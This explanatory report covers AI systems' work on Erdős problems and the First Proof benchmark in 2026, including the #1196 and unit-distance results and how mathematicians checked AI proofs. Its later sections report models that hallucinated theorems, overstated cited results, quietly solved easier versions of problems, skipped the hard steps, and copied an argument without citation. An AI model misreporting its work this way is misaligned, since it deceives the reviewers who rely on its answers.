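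Tao was struck by how much the solution depended on a diverse set of people, publications and tools. The contributors had assembled everything within 48 hours, and he thought one or two mathematicians with simpler tools would have needed weeks or even months. Nobody can test that estimate, but the order of events supports part of it. Aristotle's proof was not new, but it got people working again on a problem they had left alone for almost three months. Tao described the combination of different methods in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026): "This guy's got a shovel. This guy's got a pickax."

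### Problem #848: one unexpected number

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. Problem #848 concerns sets *A* of whole numbers up to *N* such that *ab* + 1 is never squarefree for any *a* and *b* in *A*, including *a* = *b*. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50, so 25 divides *ab* + 1 for any two of them. The numbers that leave remainder 18 form another. Each set contains 4% of all numbers, and Erdős asked whether this is the largest possible share when *N* is large.

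*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that a search with AlphaEvolve easily found the set Erdős had in mind but none larger. Such a search cannot rule out a larger set, so the problem needed a proof.

Van Doorn had shown in the website's comments that *A* contains at most about 10.5% of the numbers, using only the condition for *a* = *b*. The square of a prime *p* can divide *a*² + 1 only if *p* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. Even then, it does so for only two of every *p*² values of *a*.

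Mehtaab Sawhney also wanted to use the condition for different *a* and *b*. In a prompt based on a comment by Cambie, he suggested to GPT-5 Pro that the existing bound counted some numbers too generously. He also suggested a stability argument, meaning a proof that any set close to the maximum size must closely resemble the best known one. After 21 minutes, GPT-5 proposed looking at what happens if *A* contains a single unexpected number.

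Suppose that *A* contains a number *b* with a remainder other than 7 or 18. If *a* has remainder 7 or 18, then 25 cannot divide *ab* + 1, so the square of another prime must. This happens for at most 37% of such *a*. Numbers with remainder 7 or 18 make up 8% of all numbers, so they contribute at most about 2.9% to *A*. Numbers with other remainders must satisfy van Doorn's condition with a prime of at least 13, so they contribute at most about 2.5%. *A* therefore contains no more than 5.5% of all numbers.

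GPT-5 tried to lower this bound further but made numerous errors. Sawhney and Mark Sellke completed the proof themselves, mainly by considering even and odd numbers separately. If *b* is even, for example, *ab* + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it. This removes the smallest square available and brings the bound below 4%. They found a bound below 4% in every case where *A* contains anything besides numbers with one of the two remainders:

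| What *A* contains | Largest possible share |
|---|---|
| An even number with another remainder | 3.77% |
| Odd numbers with other remainders, but no even numbers | 3.58% |
| Odd numbers with other remainders, and an even number with remainder 7 or 18 | 3.36% |
| Only numbers with remainder 7 or 18, including some of each | 2.94% |

A set of the largest possible size must therefore consist entirely of numbers with remainder 7 or entirely of numbers with remainder 18.

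Bubeck and colleagues describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". That description seems fair, since the model's idea roughly halved the best bound, but people suggested the general approach and corrected the execution. Sawhney and Sellke also noticed that models often miss an "obvious" example that rules out a strategy. They thought this was because mathematicians rarely publish explanations of why an approach fails, so models have few of them to learn from.

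### Who did which task

The table compares the three joint cases with #728.

| Task | #728 | #367 | #1026 | #848 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Barreto | Van Doorn | Weisenberg, Cambie and van Doorn; later Alexeev | Sawhney |
| Fixing its meaning | Forum members | Not in dispute | Weisenberg, van Doorn and Bloom | Not in dispute |
| Finding the idea | GPT-5.2 Pro | Van Doorn | Aristotle, KoishiChan, Tao, Alexeev and Wu | Van Doorn, Cambie and GPT-5 Pro |
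| Proving the steps | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | Van Doorn, Gemini Deep Think and Tao | Aristotle for *k*² piles; people for the rest | Sawhney and Sellke |
| Checking | Lean | Gemini Deep Think, Tao and Lean | Lean for *k*² piles; people for the rest | Sawhney and Sellke |
| Searching for earlier proofs | Forum members | No earlier proof on the site's page in January | People, after AI tools had failed | Sawhney and Sellke, with GPT-5 |
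| Writing up | Sothanaphan, with ChatGPT | Tao | Tao | Sawhney and Sellke |

In all four cases, people chose the problem and settled any doubts about its meaning. The cases differ most in who found the idea, the part mathematicians usually value most.

### Tao's four-step range

In January 2026, Tao wrote that there were now enough examples to show a trade-off. The more an AI had contributed to a solution, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. He described a range with four steps:

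1. AI autonomously finds a short solution that mostly follows a standard technique. In many of these cases, people later found a very similar published result.
2. AI modifies an existing solution, which may come from a person or another AI. It might turn a partial solution into a full one or improve the constants in a proof.
3. People and AI work together in complex ways, with AI supplying crucial calculations or proofs of key steps. The results are moderately complicated and novel.
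4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for secondary tasks such as code, numerical work, references or pictures.

The autonomous proof of #728 belongs to the first step, and the sharper constants Sothanaphan later worked out with ChatGPT to the second. Problems #367, #848 and #1026 fit the third. Alexeev and Dustin Mixon's paper on #707 is close to the fourth, because they found the counterexample themselves and used ChatGPT to formalize it.

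Some of this pattern comes from selection. Nobody needs to collaborate on a problem that a model can solve in 15 minutes, so the problems left for joint work are mostly ones that AI could not solve alone. The mathematicians at the fourth step had often chosen hard problems for their own reasons. They used AI only for references or pictures, so their work does not show how it would have done on the main question. People also judge a problem's difficulty partly by its solution, and a problem looks easier after a chatbot has solved it.

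But selection is only part of the explanation. Aletheia tried all 700 problems then marked open, and its few autonomous solutions were mostly very simple. That result is better evidence than a comparison of announced successes that there was a real limit on what AI could do alone that winter.

That limit lasted only until May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture without mathematical help from people. The trade-off is therefore best read as describing the tools available in January, and it does not imply that an autonomous solution must be easy.

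### New kinds of work

Liam Price, who left college after studying some mathematics, became skilled at getting proofs out of ChatGPT. He asks for a solution, gives it to a fresh chat to check, and repeats this until the argument seems to work. He says he cannot verify the final result, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

In April, Price gave ChatGPT a more significant problem, #1196, which is about how large a set of whole numbers can be if none of them divides another. Checking the proof took expertise. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University told Scientific American that an expert had to "sift through" the model's output to understand the argument. He and Tao then shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. Price and Barreto are among their co-authors on the resulting paper, according to Quanta Magazine.

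Before the unit distance result, hobbyists and undergraduates had produced more of the new solutions than the AI companies, which surprised Bloom. His website gave them a group of volunteers who would read a proof and look for earlier ones, which the companies had to organize for themselves. KoishiChan's find for #281, for example, depended on connecting two old theorems, which neither Neel Somani nor his model had done.

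Bloom's role is largely to judge which reading of a question to list and whether a solution answers it. In December, a member of the Lean community's forum suggested adding AI features to his site (*the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*, 2025). Bloom declined because he wanted the site to remain a "purely human benchmark". He does not use AI to collect or transcribe the problems, but contributors may use it for solutions.

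Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* traces the idea of splitting mathematics among many contributors to the Polymath Project, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009 so that anyone could contribute to a problem online. A moderator had to check every contribution, which limited how far the method could grow. In 2023 Tao led a group that formalized one of his own theorems in Lean. He divided the proof into lemmas of about five lines, volunteers claimed them, and Lean checked their work. Aristotle and similar systems can now do much of what those volunteers did.

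Most of the mathematicians who first checked Aletheia's answers for Feng and colleagues were not experts in the relevant fields, but they could still rule out most of the wrong answers. The "lengthiest and most arduous step" was tracing earlier literature and the problems' intended meaning, for which the team's own specialists sometimes had to consult outside experts.

Feng and colleagues argue that claims about AI accelerating research are usually based on successful cases and leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching for possible plagiarism.

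Tao later described a growing mismatch between generating proofs, verifying them and digesting them. He thought mathematics was moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance" but had not adapted its institutions or habits. Lean can do much of the verification, but it does little to help a person understand a proof.

Some experienced mathematicians have stopped working on Erdős problems. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen, no longer tries because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Van Doorn continues because he enjoys it. He admits that current models are better at mathematics than he is, but says the proofs he eventually writes are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

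### Who should write the paper

Feng and colleagues believe mathematics papers should always be written by people, even when the AI-generated content is entirely correct. They say an author has to answer for the mathematics and for properly crediting earlier work, "a responsibility that only humans can bear". For their own paper, they rewrote Aletheia's solutions, correcting small mistakes but keeping the logic, and promised to publish the original outputs alongside the paper.

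Their argument is convincing about responsibility but less so about who has to write the text. Sothanaphan let ChatGPT draft much of his paper on #728, then checked all of it by hand. *Kernel-Checked Frontier Certificates for Erdős Problem 414* (2026) similarly used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to draft arguments and text, write programs and, in separate sessions, review the manuscript for errors. Its authors state that they checked every proof and "take full responsibility for the content". Readers can hold these people just as accountable as if they had typed every word.

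The arrangement fails when no person checks the proof, and a named author then gives readers little assurance that it is correct. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the necessary background were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had generated the proof, checked it and written the text. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas were not his. *Short Proofs in Combinatorics, Probability and Number Theory II*, by Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues, lists five people as authors but attributes each of the five proofs to an internal OpenAI model, so readers can see both who is responsible for the paper and where the mathematics came from. The original paper on the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author and names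 no individual as responsible for the proof. Nine mathematicians signed a companion paper that confirmed it.

It is less clear how to credit people who do neither the proving nor the writing. Sawhney and Sellke named van Doorn, Weisenberg and Cambie for their comments on #848. But when a forum member finds an old proof, that usually ends the claim to a new result, and there may be no paper in which to thank them. Formalizers had a similar problem before AI took over much of their work. During Tao's 2023 project, Johan Commelin of Utrecht University warned that it was still unclear how mathematicians would credit formalization or how much it would count on the job market. Tao offered to mention people's contributions in reference letters.

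## Tao's view that AI was solving the easiest problems, and how it has held up

In January 2026, Terence Tao thought the problems AI had solved were mostly among the easiest on Bloom's website. The evidence from that month supports him. By the end of May, however, AI had solved a problem that specialists had tried and failed to solve, and another that Bloom had listed among the top ten.

### What Tao said

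Harvey (2026), in *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, reported on 12 January that Tao considered these problems the "lowest-hanging fruit", which Harvey explained as problems that standard techniques can solve. Harvey did not say where Tao had used the phrase. Harvey also wrote that Tao considered the new proofs original, including the one for #397, which people soon matched to a Chinese olympiad question.

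Tao (2026) put it more carefully in a post of 17 January, describing the AI solutions as "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end of the difficulty spectrum". He did not think they were yet a sign that "the median Erdos problem is anywhere within reach". But with over 600 problems still open, he thought even a success rate of 1 to 2% gave an "impressively large (and non-trivial)" set of contributions. In his earlier post on #728, he had also written of a "genuine increase in capability" in recent months. He was describing which problems the tools of the time could solve, and he made no forecast about later tools.

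The main reason for Tao's view is that many of the open problems, even old ones, had received little attention, and a model can try all of them, including those no specialist would choose. A model that can apply only standard methods will still solve some problems if it tries enough of them. In April, Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", which he called tedious and thankless work for people.

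Daniel Litt took a similar view of what the models lacked. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he said they had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required" and could not do any task that takes a person six months.

### How to tell whether a problem was easy

Tao's view is difficult to test because people often judge a problem by its solution. If any problem with a short solution counts as easy, and AI finds only short solutions, then AI solves only easy problems by definition. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto warned that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed.

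A fair test of Tao's view needs evidence of a problem's difficulty from before it was solved. A problem is more likely to be easy if few papers mention it, nobody has published a partial result or reported an attempt, and Erdős offered no prize. The same is true if its wording changed recently, as with #728, because people may never have worked on the current version.

These signs can mislead because mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts. The reporting bias that Tao described for AI therefore also affects what we know about people's efforts. Several experts may have tried and failed to solve a problem that has no recorded attempts.

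### Problem #1196: primitive sets

Problem #1196 already had a substantial history when Liam Price gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Examples include the primes and, for any fixed *k*, the numbers with exactly *k* prime factors, counting repeats. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over every *a* in it, leaving out the trivial set {1}. In 1935 he proved that none of these sums exceeds a fixed limit. The sum for the primes is about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a larger one.

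In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the limit is lower for sets of large numbers. If every number in the set is at least *x*, the sum would be at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The limit cannot be below 1, because the sums for numbers with exactly *k* prime factors approach 1 as *k* increases. Lichtman had lowered the upper limit to about 1.399, but according to Scientific American he got stuck trying to prove the full conjecture.

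Price knew none of this history. He entered the problem on a Monday afternoon and got the solution from a single prompt. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) rewrote and extended the solution in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*.

Their version uses chains of numbers in which each divides the one before, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. If we choose the chain at random, the probabilities that it contains each number in the set therefore add up to at most 1. So if the chain contains each large number *a* with probability close to 1/(*a* log *a*), Erdős's sum can be at most slightly more than 1, as Erdős conjectured.

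The hard part is finding a random chain with these probabilities. Much of the earlier research in effect used a chain that always removes the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. On its own, this gives a limit of about 1.78. The new proof uses the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in number theory. This function assigns the weight log *p* to every power of a prime *p* and zero to every other number. The weights of a number's divisors add up to the number's logarithm, so dividing by that logarithm turns them into probabilities.

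For 12, the calculation is:

| Divide 12 by | Weight | Probability | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | log 2 | 28% | 6 |
| 3 | log 3 | 44% | 4 |
| 4 | log 2 | 28% | 3 |

The same process can run upwards from 1, with suitably adjusted probabilities. It then reaches a large number *a* with probability very close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which proves the conjecture. Tao conjectured that suitable values for this probability existed, George Lowther proved that they did, and Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto then independently found the exact formula.

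Castelvecchi reports that people who had tried the problem began by rephrasing it in terms of probability, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro worked with the original formulation. The model did not write its proof in terms of random chains, but Tao saw that the proof contained an implicit link to probability.

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on #1196 had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all begun with the same standard steps, and he thought the problem was "maybe easier than expected". Lichtman compared the solution to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". He also called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Litt, who had been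 unimpressed by earlier AI solutions, found this one "reasonably interesting".

Tao's remark explains why #1196 stayed open for so long, but the problem differs from the January ones because it had not been neglected. Specialists had worked on it and published partial results. They had missed the right first step, and the problem looked easy only once someone knew that step.

The method was also useful elsewhere. A similar autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved #1217, another conjecture from the 1960s, which says that a sufficiently dense set of whole numbers must contain an infinite chain of a certain density. With more help from people, AI also contributed to a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem and to a proof of a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which Alexeev and colleagues describe as a "master theorem" for the area. Even so, Tao thought in April that the method's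 long-term significance was still unclear.

### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem, #90 on Bloom's website, was much better known. On 16 April 2026, Bloom included it in a blog post called "Top 10 Erdős Problems". He wrote the post because AI solutions to much easier problems had led some people to assume that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to eventually make progress on a couple of the ten. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May.

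Erdős's own construction for the problem starts with a square grid. The distance between two grid points is the square root of a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such a sum in several ways. For example,

325 = 1² + 18² = 6² + 17² = 10² + 15².

A point well inside a large grid therefore has 24 others at distance √325. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √325 turns all these distances into 1. Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, and *n* points can have about *n*^(1+*c*/log log *n*) unit distances, where *c* is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent, *c*/log log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra part does so for every arrangement. Mathematicians had proved in 1984 that the number of unit distances is at most a constant times *n*^(4/3), and nobody had improved that exponent.

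The OpenAI model found arrangements of *n* points, for arbitrarily large *n*, with at least *n*^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is a fixed positive number. Its construction generalizes the grid, whose points can be written as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems called number fields, which extend the fractions to include roots of more complicated polynomials.

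In the fields the model used, there are *f* essentially different ways to place each number in the complex plane, and *f* can be as large as we like. The construction selects numbers with a bounded denominator that stay within a fixed distance of a chosen centre in all *f* placements. It then draws them as points using just one of these placements.

The next step is to find numbers with absolute value 1, because adding one of them moves a point by exactly one unit. In these fields, a number with absolute value 1 in one placement has absolute value 1 in all of them. So if a selected point is at least one unit inside the boundary in every placement, the point it moves to is also in the selection, and the two points form a unit pair.

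The moves are built from prime numbers. In the ordinary grid, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has absolute value 1. In a larger field, a single prime can split into *f* pairs of factors. There is a choice to make for each pair, so the number of possible moves can grow exponentially with *f*.

Suppose there are *n* = *A*^*f* points, and on average each is one unit from *B*^*f* others, with *B* greater than 1. The number of unit pairs is then about

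*A*^*f* × *B*^*f* = *n*^(1 + log *B*/log *A*),

apart from a factor of a half. Since *A* and *B* stay the same as *f* grows, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. To keep them the same, the model used an infinite sequence of fields that mathematicians already knew how to build from work published in 1964. Arul Shankar, also of the University of Toronto, summarized the change from Erdős's approach: Erdős fixed the number system and used more and more primes, while the model fixed the primes and enlarged the number system.

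### How people improved the disproof

The model's proof was valid but more complicated than necessary. It needed several primes to split in this way, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. Alon and colleagues use his idea to give a proof of a few pages, with 101 as an example of a suitable prime.

In that example, ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, so the number of points, *n*, would need about 5 × 10^36 digits for *n*^ε to reach 2. An ε this small is enough to disprove the conjecture, but it leaves much room for improvement. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) followed in the same month, and Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved on the model's result within weeks.

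Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture. The conjecture is that if you list all the sums and all the products of pairs from a set of numbers, at least one of the two lists must be very long. The four found sets of real numbers for which both lists are shorter than the conjecture allows. The version for whole numbers is still open.

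### Was the unit distance problem easy too?

Every sign available beforehand suggested that the problem was hard. Erdős had offered $500 for a solution, and Bloom's page listed 14 of Erdős's references to it. Noga Alon considered it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it.

Several mathematicians who studied the disproof nevertheless found reasons why the problem was easier than its reputation suggested. Most people had tried to prove the conjecture because Erdős believed it. Bloom wrote that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time trying to disprove the conjecture, consider other number fields worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish the argument.

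Even a mathematician who looked in the right area could easily have given up. Sawin showed that for any single number field, the natural generalization of the grid gives only Erdős's original bound, so nothing suggests that larger fields would help. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using different fields of limited size. He had considered letting the size grow but found the idea "very scary", because such arguments are hard to keep track of and often fail.

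Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who wrote the commentary could have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. But before the AI's solution, nobody had a reason to bring them together to look. Litt also used the term "low-hanging fruit" for well-known problems with short, clever solutions. He suggested that people miss such solutions because they settle on a wrong belief or do not know the relevant area. Yet he called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

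Timothy Gowers proposed comparing the difficulty of proofs by finding the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct each one. Since an expert could also try every possible hint of a given length, he suggested a score of roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *k* is the length of the hints in binary digits and *t* is the time the expert then needs. An unexpected hint should count for more than its length.

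For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is only one bit of information, but it would have surprised Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little and never considered that the conjecture might be false. Another hint would be to try a sequence of larger and larger number fields. Gowers suspected that the full list of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of Erdős's related distinct distances problem. Their proof had brought several surprising new ideas into the field.

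He admitted that he was "speculating wildly", and an estimate like this still requires seeing the solution first. Its advantage is that it treats AI and human proofs alike. It also distinguishes problems that are easy because people neglected them from those that are easy because an expert would need only a few hints. People had not neglected the unit distance problem, but it may have been easy in the second sense.

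Gowers predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

### How well the view has held up

Tao's view fit well with what AI could do alone in January. Most of the autonomous solutions relied on standard methods, and several matched earlier proofs. The result for #281 was the hardest to dismiss, because its method was new to the problem.

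Tao's view failed as a guide to later models within about four months. AI solved one of Bloom's top ten while hundreds of less prominent problems remained open, although the view implied that it would work up gradually from the easiest. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model had made ten further advances, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine does not name the three, so it is hard to judge their difficulty from its report. The later results on FrontierMath Erdős are stronger evidence, because Bloom had chosen those problems for their difficulty before the models tried them.

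Tao's remark about the median problem has held up better. Judging by the website's totals, roughly 600 or more of the 696 problems open in late January were still open in mid-October. Some may be open only because nobody has run a strong model on them for long enough. But the count shows that AI solved a famous problem without having solved all the easier ones.

One reason is that a problem can be easy for an AI and hard for people, or the reverse. Bloom told Physics World in May that AI did much better in some areas of mathematics than in others, and that he knew of nothing interesting it had done in category theory, a particularly abstract field. Models also had an advantage wherever success depended on knowing many fields and working through ideas that were likely to fail. People had been ranking the problems by how hard people had found them, which is only partly related to how hard they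 are for a model.

### Tao's concern about running out of good problems

By September, Tao was worried about AI's effect on problems that people did want to work on. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on 9 September, Tao wrote that "good, fruitful open problems" were being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce.

A good problem can occupy researchers for years and lead them to new methods and questions. Tao warned that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project reached its full potential. Researchers might then keep promising ideas to themselves, which he thought would reverse centuries of open science and do serious long-term damage.

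The harder Erdős problems are being solved faster, though Erdős problems as a whole are not running out. According to Epoch AI (2026), a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős had solutions within three months of the set's creation.

A solution can also open up new questions. For both #1196 and the unit distance problem, mathematicians worked out why the AI's argument succeeded and applied it to other conjectures. Litt hoped that running AI through whole lists of problems might help people decide where to direct their own attention. Tao is concerned about what happens if the models get to these new questions before people do.

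## How mathematicians received confident AI-written proofs

A language model writes a wrong proof as fluently as a right one, so mathematicians could not judge the AI solutions of early 2026 by how they sounded. Experts had to read them, which took far longer than the models took to write them. Opinions also differed on how much the correct solutions mattered.

### "Proof by intimidation"

Mathematicians have long joked about "proof by intimidation," an argument that people accept because it sounds authoritative, even though they have not followed it. Gian-Carlo Rota recalled that Mark Kac coined the phrase to describe the lectures of William Feller, who would raise his voice at anyone who pointed out a mistake.

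In May 2025, Epoch AI invited 30 mathematicians to Berkeley to write questions that they could answer and OpenAI's model o4-mini could not. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that each such question earned its author $7,500, and that the group eventually found ten. Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences compared the model to a very good graduate student but worried that people would trust it too much, saying, "I think o4-mini has mastered proof by intimidation."

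Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, one of the meeting's leaders, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level problem. The model solved it in about ten minutes and wrote that no citation was necessary because it had computed the "mystery number" itself. Ono was a paid consultant for Epoch AI, which had written its original set of questions for OpenAI.

In February 2026, Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* applied the phrase in its title to AI-written proofs in general, without judging the Erdős solutions. In it, Terence Tao explained that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasize the wrong things. Readers could therefore spot many bad papers without working through them, but Tao said that "AI has broken that signal."

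Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that 12 or 13 new papers in his field in September and October 2025 named the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in the title or abstract, and that all but one were nonsense. For a long time, cranks could not write anything comprehensible about the conjecture because it is so hard even to state. Litt could not prove that a language model had written the nonsense papers, but the style made it quite clear to him. Spotting such a paper used to take him about ten seconds and now took a few minutes. He had to read one of them to the middle because the introduction was perfectly reasonable.

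Tao thinks readers have lost a useful warning sign, since bad writing used to suggest that a proof might be wrong. Good writing never guaranteed that a proof was correct. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, the audience applauded and newspapers celebrated, but a reviewer found a serious flaw that took another year to fix.

Tao (2026) later argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that polish can be a problem even when a proof is correct. He described the "natural friction" in a person's writing, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows the reader where the difficulty lies. As an example, he showed a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that Tao had covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. An AI-written proof may make the hard steps look as easy as the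 routine ones, so it is hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

### First Proof's first round

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) began as an experiment by 11 mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, to test how well AI could prove the kind of statement that comes up in ordinary research. They set ten questions from their own unpublished work. Most were lemmas for larger results, and each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never been online. The team published the questions in early February, posted the answers in encrypted form, and gave everyone about a week to attempt them.

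The questions Epoch AI collected with the Berkeley group have a number or a formula as their answer, so a computer can check it without anyone reading the reasoning. First Proof asked for proofs, which most Erdős problems also require, and an expert has to read them.

Over the first weekend, claimed solutions filled the organizers' inboxes and social media pages. Many senders did not know the relevant fields and could not tell whether their model was right. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that 90% of the time a model "will come up with a solution" and sound confident about it. Experienced participants also had to wait for checks. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos wrote in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that they had "AI-solved" (their quotation marks) two of the ten problems, and that both solutions were still being audited.

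The organizers had also tested the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, only the answers to the ninth and tenth questions were correct, and a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. Tamara Kolda, who set the tenth, found the main idea of the AI's answer in an earlier paper that the model had not cited. She still thought the answer was better than her own because its method needed less computation, and she planned to borrow from it.

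### Typical faults

A common fault in AI-written proofs is to cite a theorem as stronger than it is. Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch as a detailed proof and treated his question as settled. In First Proof's second round, in June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem. Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had set a problem in geometry, and the model cited one of his earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem, but a reader who didn't check the reference would have seen nothing wrong. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) quotes a referee's remark that the answer "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

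Some answers solved an easier problem. Paul Nelson of Aarhus University had asked for a single function that works in every case of a certain kind. Several attempts used a different function for each case, which is much easier and already well known. Only some of them included a statement that the result was weaker.

Williams's question had a similar loophole, which she had tried to close. She asked for a random process that moves between states and, in the long run, spends a prescribed share of its time in each. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method, does this for any shares. Suppose the process should spend three quarters of its time in state A and one quarter in state B. The algorithm accepts every proposed move from B to A but only one in three from A to B. Moves in the two directions then balance, since a third of three quarters is one quarter. But the algorithm uses the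 prescribed shares to set its rules, and Williams had specifically asked for rules that do not. The best answers in the organizers' tests used the algorithm anyway.

An error can also be hard to find in a plausible argument. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University had asked whether one can always smooth a special kind of surface made of flat faces. The two best answers smoothed the surface near its corners and edges separately and then joined the pieces. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap, because the argument included no check that the choices made in different places were compatible. He found the error in one of the answers only after reading it carefully. The argument relied on keeping the regions around the edges separate from those around the corners, although every edge ends at a corner.

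Referees in the second round repeatedly found that the models proved the routine parts in meticulous detail but gave little detail on the hardest steps, sometimes only referring to "standard arguments". Such answers are slow to check because most of the text is correct and the reader has to work out which sentence the proof depends on.

The models did not always claim to have an answer. When Daniel Spielman of Yale University asked whether a certain constant exists, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer the question but gave a correct upper bound for the constant.

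Litt described the difference from human mistakes by telling Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that "the models are not very honest." Tao's explanation does not require intent. He thinks generative AI optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory answer, which makes it unusually good at producing answers that look right but are wrong.

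### How many answers were right

OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten questions on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Within a week, after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, the company concluded that its answer to the second question was wrong, which left five. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, passed on experts' requests for clarification, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts.

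Google said that no person had intervened in Aletheia's attempts. Six of them seemed to be right, though experts disagreed about one. Litt estimated that the models had together solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems and produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". If all 11 of the companies' answers were correct and the combined total was eight, both systems solved only three of the same problems. Public models solved three problems in all, including the two from the organizers' tests.

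The organizers' assessment was mixed. In February Abouzaid said that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", while he and his colleagues were trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century. By March Williams was "quite impressed" with the models. Abouzaid said the team had learned from the round how difficult checking can be, because the models make mistakes that no person who understood the vocabulary would make. An expert looking for the usual human errors can therefore miss them.

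### The cost of checking

In the second round, thirty referees met at Harvard for two days in June to grade 39 anonymized answers, each limited to 12 pages. If all of them attended both days, the grading took 60 person-days, or about a day and a half per answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers cost between $8 and $16 each to produce, and the nine with recorded times took under 40 minutes on average.

Mathematicians spent some of their effort tracing credit. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had set one of the problems, and all the answers to it followed the outline of a recent paper of his. One answer copied parts of his argument almost line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing him. It passed with minor revisions because the mathematics was correct, but the organizers wrote that a journal would probably have rejected it immediately.

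First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong answers in its third round, in October, to give systems a reason to withhold them. Anthropic's entry, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three of the five answers it submitted were correct. The best system, ProofCouncil, got nine of ten right. Liam Price had been one of its developers for the second round.

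Confidence was a better guide to correctness in October than in February, at least for the best systems. An entry built on Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model, still made major errors in every answer. Correct answers often had other shortcomings. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten answers.

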